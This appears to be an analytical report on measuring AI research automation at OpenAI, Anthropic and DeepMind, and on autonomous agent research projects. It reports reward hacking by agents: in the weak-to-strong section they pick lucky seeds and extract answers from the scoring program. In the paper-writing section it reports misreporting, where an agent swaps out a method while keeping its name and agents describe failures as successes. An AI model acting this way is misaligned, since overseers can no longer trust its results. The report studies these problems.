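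The mix of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose a new model raises success to 80% on the easier tasks and 40% on the harder ones, and researchers respond by giving it mostly hard work, so easier tasks drop back to 10% of the total. The overall success rate is then 44%, slightly lower than before, even though the new model is 20 percentage points better on both kinds of task.

Changes in the mix of tasks may have pushed OpenAI's success rate in both directions. Its September report describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the rate, while the growth in monitoring work would tend to raise it. The mix also changed among Claude Code users. Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, as people turned to running software, analyzing data and writing documents.

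The mix of tasks would have to shift a great deal to explain all of OpenAI's gain. Success rates for monitoring and serving code differ by 54 points. If those rates held within the two-to-four-hour band, about 43% of the band's tasks (23 divided by 54) would have had to move from serving code to monitoring to raise the overall rate by 23 points. Success may vary more widely within each kind of task, so 43% is not a strict minimum. But a shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, and better models probably account for much of the rise.

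### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic asked more broadly how much of all its AI research and development Claude does, including the work that people have not handed over. It answered with an index based on Epoch AI's automation levels. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

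By August, 26% of the work Anthropic measured was at AL4, meaning Claude led it, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, full autonomy. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly.

The jump from under 1% to 26% is partly due to counting only work that reaches a threshold. If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then at least 64% is at AL3, one level below "leads". Some of that work may be close to the AL4 threshold, so a modest improvement in Claude or a slightly more generous rater could raise much of it to AL4 at once. The February figure could have been close to zero even if Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks.

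A single percentage for "work" also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a team has nine tasks that take an hour each and one that takes 91 hours. If Claude leads the nine one-hour tasks, it leads 90% of the tasks but only 9% of the hours.

Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's own contribution to the research. Using separate models prevents a model from grading its own answer, but the models may still share blind spots. A work record written by Claude may also cover Claude's part more fully than a corridor conversation in which two people decided what to do. The error could also go the other way, as it did in Anthropic's API study, where Claude sometimes overstated human involvement. The level of the index is therefore less certain than its direction. A constant bias would affect February and August alike, and bias alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from 1% to 26%.

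### Success on open-ended sessions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains a figure that looks much more like OpenAI's. It reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of Anthropic staff's most open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. A Claude judge rated a session successful only if the agent clearly accomplished the user's tasks without needing corrections.

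One such session began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found an obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, then reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

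This 76% is hard to compare with OpenAI's 35% because the two labs grouped their sessions differently. Their definitions of success are close, since both exclude sessions that needed correcting. But Anthropic sorted sessions into four tiers by the nature of the task, from trivial to open-ended, while OpenAI sorted them by human hours. An open-ended problem has no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. It may take a skilled person 30 minutes or three days. Some open-ended problems still have answers that are easy to check. The crash was one, because engineers could see whether the jobs still crashed, but there is no such test for choosing a research direction.

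The trend has the same weakness as OpenAI's. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in the success rate. A 50-point rise is large for a fluctuation, but staff who have watched Claude solve vague problems may start leaving out details they would once have specified, including on easy problems that would raise the success rate.

### Code changes at Google DeepMind

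In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI was already writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. However, its research chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview the following month that using AI to help build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

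The two facts about code are compatible because writing code is different from deciding what it should do. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic staff merged in May, but Anthropic says its engineers direct and review that code. By DeepMind's standard, much of that work would probably count as needing a human.

DeepMind's 88% implies that about 12% of code changes went through with no human steering or contribution. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, but the gap may come from what each lab counted. OpenAI's percentage covers only tasks that researchers gave to agents, while DeepMind's appears to cover code changes in general, including any that people made themselves. The two figures could therefore describe the same lab. If its researchers gave agents a quarter of their tasks, and the agents completed 46% of those unaided, agents would complete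 about 12% of all the tasks by themselves.

Counting code changes is also different from counting tasks, because one long task may produce many changes or none, as Jellyfish Research found with the longest Claude Code turns. Many of the changes in the 12% may be routine one- or two-line updates, which would matter little to research even if agents made all of them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

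The companies reported all of these figures themselves. METR's study of Anthropic is the main outside check, although it measured the pace of progress, not the share of work that runs without human help. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models between August and October 2026, along with data on training compute, staffing and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

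METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

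Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. According to Mowshowitz, the labs' unreleased models make a steady acceleration much clearer, while someone looking only at public models could argue that the trend did not change apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

Research can double in pace without half of it running by itself. If Anthropic's 26% were a share of its researchers' time, and the work Claude leads took up none of that time, people could get through at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much work as before. In this simple model, most of a doubling has to come from work that people still direct. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speed-up also comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet achieve anything major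 entirely by itself in the parts of training that matter most, though researchers did describe "signs of life" there.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and describe how they affected its findings. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

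METR published its benchmark-based estimates of the pace, including the lower figure of 1.4 times, so readers can see how much the choice of data affects the result. METR also found that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for that finding because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

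METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, of METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic seemed to have passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

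### Which figures can be compared

Apart from METR's estimate of the pace, the main figures are percentages of different things and use different criteria for what an agent must do to be counted.

| Lab and date | Figure | Percentage of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents | Success with no intervention |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 35% | Four-to-eight-hour tasks given to agents | Success with no intervention |
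| Anthropic, May 2026 | 76% | The most open-ended Claude Code sessions | Clear success with no corrections |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work | Claude does most of the task and a person supervises |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | about 12% | Code changes | No human steering or contribution |

The safest comparisons are within one row over time. OpenAI's March and October figures share a definition, so the doubling on two-to-four-hour tasks is informative even if the classifier overcounts, provided it overcounted to the same degree in both months and the mix of tasks didn't change much. The same applies to Anthropic's index between February and August.

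OpenAI's unaided success and Anthropic's session success are the two labs' most similar measures. They would be comparable if each company ran the other's classifier on its own sessions, or if Anthropic sorted its sessions by human hours. Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with either measure, because Claude can lead a task in which a person corrects its course several times, which OpenAI would not count as unaided. An agent can also complete a small piece of a project without help while people lead the project as a whole.

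Even counts of agent hours aren't comparable between labs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That is nearly twice OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 to 1 for the same month, but Anthropic's figure covers the whole company, including sales and legal work, while OpenAI's covers its research organization. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. If no one intervenes at such a company, it may be partly because no one has time to read much of the output.

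Researchers outside the labs had asked for better data before most of these figures appeared. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing evidence, mostly benchmark scores, might not reflect how far companies had automated their research and could not show whether people's ability to oversee that research was keeping up. They proposed metrics for tracking both.

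OpenAI already sorts its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's list of tasks, and Anthropic rates its work on Epoch AI's automation levels. If both companies published how often their agents succeed unaided, for the same kinds of task and the same bands of human hours, outsiders could compare them directly. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The outside evaluators could check a sample of Claude's ratings by hand, including sessions in which nobody intervened.

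## Research projects that ran with almost no steering

The labs' figures show how often agents finish work unaided, but contain little about what happens along the way. Several teams have published detailed accounts of projects in which people set up the research and left almost every later choice to agents. These accounts show which of the supervisor's six jobs people gave up and what they had to put in place first.

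### The autoresearch loop

The simplest design is autoresearch, a small program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. An agent uses one GPU to improve the code that trains a small language model. The program has three main files. The agent may change anything in the file that contains the model and its training code, but it may not edit the file that prepares the data and measures the score. The third file contains instructions that a person writes in plain English.

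The agent first runs the original code to get a baseline score. As VibeCodeHQ describes it, the agent then repeats the same few steps until someone stops it:

1. Make one change to the training code and save it in Git.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Read the score from the log.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. The measure doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so the agent can compare very different designs. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

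With a fixed score, the supervisor has almost nothing to do during the run. The instructions already define the problem, and the agent may edit only one file. A change that breaks the model wastes five minutes and is then discarded, so nobody has to catch it. The score determines whether each change is an improvement, regardless of the agent's opinion.

The score doesn't measure whether an improvement matters outside the test. A smaller model gets through more text in five minutes of training, so it may beat a larger one that would be far better after a day, and in that case the loop would keep the smaller model.

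Nor can the score separate a real improvement from a lucky run. Training the same code twice gives slightly different scores, and the loop keeps any change that beats the best score so far. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes overnight and none of them has any real effect. Counting the baseline as the first run, the chance that the *k*th run is the best so far is 1/*k*, because each of the *k* runs is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of changes the agent keeps is therefore

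1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

In the morning, the log would list about four improvements. If the random variation follows a bell curve, the final score would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the code's true average. Running the final version several more times would reveal the mistake, but the loop doesn't do this.

### Nine agents and a safety problem

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a similar approach on an open problem in AI safety. Researchers study whether a weak model can train a stronger one because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, as they describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

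The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a way to train the strong model on those labels. Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

where *S* is the strong model's accuracy, *W* is the weak model's accuracy, and *C* is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets it to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

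Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, working 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the cost as about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and two people can't work anywhere near 800 hours in a week. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring program. Still, the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, and several of the agents' successful ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

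The researchers chose the problem, models, datasets and score, and gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. They improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But in development runs, agents given a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents given none, because the sequence led them to run full experiments before doing a quick test of the underlying idea.

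Anthropic later wrote that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played", but the researchers also worked to keep the agents from gaming the score. They had removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes and balanced the data to eliminate shortcuts, but the agents found others. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which bypassed both the weak and the strong model. Some agents tried many random seeds (the starting numbers that determine chance variation in training) and kept the one that happened to score highest.

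The agents even extracted correct answers from the scoring program. An agent could change its prediction for only one example and resubmit, and if the score rose, the new prediction was right. The agents used this method to recover the answers to the five examples they were least sure of. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when the environment was patched, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

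Every trick raised the score, so the researchers could not use the score to detect them. They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on the maths and coding datasets, which the agents had not used to develop them. According to *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other method worked on maths but failed on coding, where it relied on a skill the strong model lacked.

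The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. This is weak evidence against the headline result, because the method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data and was not the one that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they didn't elicit the larger model's judgements well enough, since they tried only one way of asking for them. But the test shows that a method that scores well on a small model can fail to clearly improve a large one.

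### One model as the only researcher

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent left in charge of a project for about ten weeks, compared with five days for Anthropic's agents. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. It spent about 90% of the ten weeks waiting for jobs to start or finish.

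The task was to design an image classifier. Most vision transformers cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The agent's design had to compare channels instead, which are the different features a network computes across the whole image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because it was unfamiliar, so the agent could not copy a well-known design. They supplied the question, the constraints, the computing budget and a template for each experiment. The agent proposed each change, wrote the code, interpreted the result and kept or discarded the change according to its score, as in autoresearch.

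On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The agent's first change added a feedforward layer, a standard part of most transformers, and supplied 21.4 of those 26.9 points. Twelve more experiments brought smaller gains, and then progress slowed. The agent kept only six of its next 29 changes, and those six improved accuracy by an average of 0.17 points each.

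Some of those gains may have been luck. By the same reasoning as before, 29 changes with no effect would produce about three apparent improvements on average. The brief had suggested repeating experiments with different random seeds, but the agent never proposed this itself.

The agent got past this plateau only after the researchers gave it access to research papers and let it change the model's code more freely. The share of its proposals that involved new code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. The researchers rewrote the brief at the same time, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

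Safdar and Saadeldin list every human intervention in the project, nine in total, including the original brief and the decision to stop. They describe all nine as strategic and say that the agent made every tactical decision. But several plainly steered the agent. At one point they told it that it had reached a plateau and should look for structural changes. Later they gave it five examples of bold directions, and it then tried versions of all five. Counting interventions makes the agent look more independent than it was, since one message could shape weeks of work.

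The rule of keeping only immediate improvements also shaped the research. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this is a form of greedy search, which can get stuck on a result that beats similar alternatives but isn't the best possible. An agent following this rule can't combine two changes that each do harm separately but help together. The agent also never returned to a discarded branch to build on it.

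The last phase used ImageNet, a much larger set of images. The agent kept two of 18 changes, for a total gain of 0.26 points. After the second of these, it tried five variations on the same component, and all of them failed. During this period it wrote in its notes to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it usually proposed another small variation next. The researchers then ended the project.

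They blame the rule for most of this caution and the model for the rest. They partly blame the model because the agent went back to safe ideas after a bold one failed, even when it was free to try another bold one. This split is a guess until someone runs the same project under a different rule.

Some of the agent's findings also turned out to be wrong at a larger scale. In the second phase, it moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and to a model almost four times the size. It reused its old settings without checking them, and three now had the opposite effect.

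| Setting | Effect of turning it on, CIFAR-10 | Effect of turning it on, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain answers) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path (skipping random parts of the network in training) | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

The agent retested these settings only because a person had told it to retune for the new scale. Each finding was correct where the agent made it, so checking the original experiments would not have revealed a problem. Safdar and Saadeldin note that other parts of the training procedure also changed between the phases, which may explain some of the reversals.

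Regular visits from a supervisor might shorten a plateau like this one. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project at Salesforce in which an agent reproduced a published reinforcement learning result while a person checked in once a day. The agent kept a hierarchy of short files, each summarizing the more detailed one below it, and never lost track of its work when its context was reset. But the result it was supposed to find had already been published, so the project tested the agent's memory more than its research judgement.

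### Discovery without a score

Many research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested agents on such questions, including whether an AI that plays a puzzle game forms internal plans. They used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments, write to each other and publish papers in an internal archive. The agents run on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each run lasts 300 ticks, and in every tick each agent reads what has happened and responds once. The agents had no internet access, and no person intervened.

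Without a score, agents tend to move to easier questions and then justify them as important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. They added two mechanisms to counter it.

One mechanism is a language model called the Supervisor, which can't run experiments or publish papers. Every other agent must send it a proposal and commit to that direction for a fixed number of ticks. The Supervisor lets an agent change direction early only in exceptional cases, such as when the agent lacks software it needs. The other mechanism makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and consider whether a human researcher would find its work important. In both cases the agents still choose their own directions but can't drop them as soon as the work gets hard.

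Du and Chung tested the agents on three papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the agents each paper's question and experimental materials but withheld its findings, which they had divided into 10 to 12 points. Station's final reports recovered 62.7% of the points on average. With the same amount of experiment time, OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model.

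Station did best on the puzzle-game paper, recovering 75.8% of its findings. Without the two mechanisms, that figure fell to 57.9%, and the average project length fell from 67 ticks to 55.5. The agents still found signs of planning inside the game-playing AI, but they were less likely to go on to the harder step of altering those signs to see whether the AI's behaviour changed. This is fairly good evidence that agents benefit from being held to a direction, although it comes from three runs on one task. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

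The puzzle-game paper dates from 2025, so the newer models may have seen it in training. That can't be the main reason for Station's success, because the other two systems used models from the same group and recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

The streetlight effect didn't go away entirely. Station recovered only 41.9% of the findings in a paper about how a type of neural network represents time. The agents spent much of their effort improving the networks' memory, which they could measure, and neglected the question of how that memory works.

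The agents also had poor taste in new questions. Du and Chung asked an author of the puzzle-game paper to rate 24 proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author gave 18 of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 and thought they dwelt on minor details. This is only one person's opinion, and excluding the proposals that matched the paper probably removed some of the best. But it is consistent with METR's finding that models are still bad at designing evaluations, another task where they get no feedback on whether an idea is worth pursuing.

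In two further tasks, Du and Chung let the agents explore questions without an existing paper to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another model through training data that seems unrelated, such as lists of numbers. The agents found that the trait transfers best when training adjusts a medium-sized add-on to the model. Human researchers reported the same result in a paper published after the models' training data ended. The agents then found a way to make the transfer work with a large add-on, which appears to be new. People picked these findings out of the agents' reports afterwards, so they still had to judge which results mattered.

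### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics has a better check than any score. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step and reject the proof if one doesn't follow from the others. An agent can't get Lean to accept a false theorem by writing persuasively or trying thousands of times, whereas Anthropic's agents could raise their score just by submitting repeatedly.

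Researchers can safely leave an agent alone with a mathematical problem for a long time, because Lean can check the finished proof however the agent arrived at it. If the agent works on a proof for three days, its wrong turns waste only computing time.

Checking a proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, also works when there are far too many agents for anyone to follow. In September, 10,000 agents at OpenAI found that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI checked the result in Lean.

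People still have to choose the problem and check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove. They may also help explain the result. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, people worked with it to turn them into papers, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. Lean checked these proofs, so the model did not have to be trusted to judge its own work.

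An AI proof without a Lean version needs a human reader, like any other proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. The company had cautioned that results without a formal proof might be wrong (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction.

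Errors came to light within a day in three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, but the true rate may be higher. Chen cites OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. A mathematician checking one manuscript a day would need about three working years to check all 722. The proof assistant Lean would have caught the sign error without anyone reading the proof.

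### Four attempts to write a paper

Most machine-learning research has no proof checker or single score that can show whether a paper is right. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to automate this kind of research from the first idea to the finished paper. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, handled stages such as proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and evaluating the results. Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text.

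The agents generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Trehan and Chopra asked the papers' original authors for their opinions and chose four ideas to pursue. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper showing that a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) works less well on models with stronger safety training. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

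One agent in the system was meant to decide what to do after a failure. It could revise the idea, change the hypotheses or ask another model for advice. Trehan and Chopra seldom used it, because they ended most of the failed experiments themselves. The project therefore provides little evidence about whether the agents would have recognized a dead end, which is an important part of research judgement.

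The successful paper also had more human help than its official description suggests. Trehan and Chopra told the conference that AI did at least 95% of the writing and that people only made a final check and minor edits. Elsewhere they describe two rounds of editing with Claude Code, one to tone down the paper's claims.

### What exposed the failures

The same few problems recurred across these projects, and people usually found them by comparing the agent's account with evidence the agent had not written.

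Agents often drifted from the original plan when the work became difficult. One of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects was meant to test a new kind of tree search, a method that plans by looking ahead through possible actions. The program was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour. Claude Code replaced the tree search with a simpler, standard method but kept the name. The evaluating agent noticed the change because it compared the finished program with the original hypothesis, but someone who read only the results would have missed it.

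Giving up too early is harder to spot, because an agent that quits leaves much the same record as one that faced an impossible problem. The only way to tell them apart is to try again. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, after being told not to give up, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about covering networks with loops. Du and Chung's experiment offers more systematic evidence that persistence helps, since agents that could change direction freely found less. But the agent in the ten-week project stayed too long with ideas that had stopped working, and more encouragement would only have prolonged the plateau.

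Agents that evaluate their own work can pass a mistake from one stage to the next. Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agent often relied on reports by the agent that had run the experiment, and those reports tended to describe failures as successes, even though the raw logs recorded what had happened. Even in the project that became a paper, no agent flagged a set of meaningless outputs before a person stepped in. A separate evaluator is therefore not enough if it reads only the first agent's summary.

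The agents also exaggerated the importance of their results. Drafts described the work as "the first ever paper" on a subject, regardless of what it had found. One agent went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline scored 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless. Recognizing either problem required knowledge of the field.

Trehan and Chopra suspect that models exaggerate because their training rewards them for pleasing people. The format of the work probably matters too, since a log entry that must give a number leaves less room for exaggeration than the introduction to a paper. In the ten-week project, the agent had to record its reasons before each experiment and the change in score afterwards. Safdar and Saadeldin describe the resulting log as honest and detailed enough for a person to audit.

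## Who picks the next step, and what human steering adds

Many research sessions fall between close direction and the nearly unattended projects of Wen and colleagues or Safdar and Saadeldin. The agent finishes a piece of work, proposes what to do next and waits for a reply. In the propose-and-endorse pattern, the person accepts the proposal unchanged, so the model picks the next sub-task. A session can go on like this for hours, with a human message before every step, even though the human thought of none of them.

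### Five replies to one proposal

In the invented session, the researcher replied "yes, go ahead" when the agent proposed a test of the old evaluation script. Other replies would have given her a larger part in choosing the next step.

| Pattern | Her reply | Who thought of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | "Yes, go ahead." | The agent |
| Amending | "Yes, but check the memory after each evaluation and stop if it's still rising." | The agent, with a condition from her |
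| Choosing among proposals | "Run the second of your three tests." | The agent, which wrote the list she chose from |
| Vetoing | "No, that's too many GPUs for a guess." | The agent, which has to propose something else |
| Setting the direction | "Leave the script. We upgraded the training library this week, so test the old version." | The researcher |

Every reply except the endorsement is steering. The amendment would have been the fix that used the least compute. The test ran four evaluations in three hours, so the first would have shown the leak after about 45 minutes and saved around 18 GPU-hours.

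Choosing from a list gives her more say than endorsing, but only over what is on the list. If all three tests concern the evaluation script, she can't direct the agent to the library by picking one. This matters because, in Anthropic's usage data, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches. A veto protects the GPUs but leaves the agent to come up with the next idea. To set the direction, she has to know or suspect something the agent has not considered, in this case the library upgrade.

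### A test on 129 detours

Endorsing an agent's proposals by default makes sense only if they are at least as good as what the person would have done. Anthropic tested whether they are, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as finding the cause of repeated training crashes or a model's low benchmark score.

In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour that sent the work off course before it recovered, for a total of 129 moments. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

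Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic also had a model write an "ideal" next step after seeing the whole session, to estimate the highest realistic score.

With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The 13-point rise is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger.

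Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the results don't show that models choose better than researchers in general. If two researchers each choose well 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, one will have chosen better in 70% of the moments when the other chose badly, even though they are equally good. Anthropic also makes this point, and says that the human choice serves as a yardstick for comparing models over time.

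According to a footnote in the article, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, to check the judge for bias. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which rules out a judge that nearly always favors Claude. A model that suggests the same strong move as the researcher can't clearly beat it, so the models weren't necessarily wrong the other 80% of the time.

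### What a random sample would add

The two results give a rough idea of how a model might do over a whole session. Suppose that a share *d* of a researcher's choices are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model's suggestion would then be better with a frequency of

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*).

If one choice in five is a detour, this comes to about 29%. It exceeds 50% only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices are detours, which would be an unusually high share. The formula leaves out choices that are neither good nor bad, and the 20% covers the models in general, not Mythos Preview alone. But it still shows how much the headline figure depends on which moments Anthropic selected.

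Sampling moments at random would replace this guesswork with a measurement. The sample would include the many routine choices where any sensible step will do. Researchers could also record how much each better choice helped, since a win rate counts a suggestion that saves ten minutes the same as one that saves three days.

Another problem, which a random sample would not fix, is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew that the researcher's detour had gone badly but could only estimate how the alternative would have gone. A judge with hindsight also marks down reasonable choices that fail. In the invented session, it was sensible to suspect the new evaluation script, but a judge who already knew about the library would have marked that choice down. Running both steps from the same saved point would show which was better, but it would take twice as much computing.

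A model that chooses worse steps on average can still help a researcher who knows when to follow its suggestions. Knowing when is difficult because a detour seldom looks like one at the time. A researcher who asks for the model's suggestion before settling on a step, and reconsiders when the two disagree, would get some of the benefit without accepting every proposal.

### Eight hours with a stronger or a weaker model

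Single steps also don't show how much a person or a model contributes to a finished piece of work. METR came closer to measuring this in its November pilot, which randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants all had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run as fast as possible.

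Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants were randomly assigned a model, which makes this more convincing than a survey of users, where the better researchers might have preferred the newer model. But the study was a trial run of the method on a single task, and METR calls the write-up an unpolished note.

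The speed-up is a ratio of times, which can exaggerate a small difference in results. Optimizing a program usually gets harder as the easy gains run out. If the participants with Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last three hours, a slightly better model would have been enough to match their final result early.

The 1.8 figure also compares two models that each had a person's help, so it measures the value of a better model, not of the person. The blog post *Cyborg evals* describes measuring the person's contribution by comparing a model working alone with the same model working with a human. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes, an agent alone gets it down to 20, and the agent and a researcher together get it down to 15. The agent alone saves 40 of the 45 minutes that the pair saves, or 89%. When that share reaches 100%, the person adds nothing to the task, and plotting the share for each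 new model gives a forecast of when that will happen. Both runs need the same computing budget and the same elapsed time, because an agent can keep working while its human partner sleeps.

On a task like METR's, a person may already contribute little. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't carry over to METR's script. But they suggest that a person has little to add to the search for speed-ups once someone has chosen the program and how to measure the improvement.

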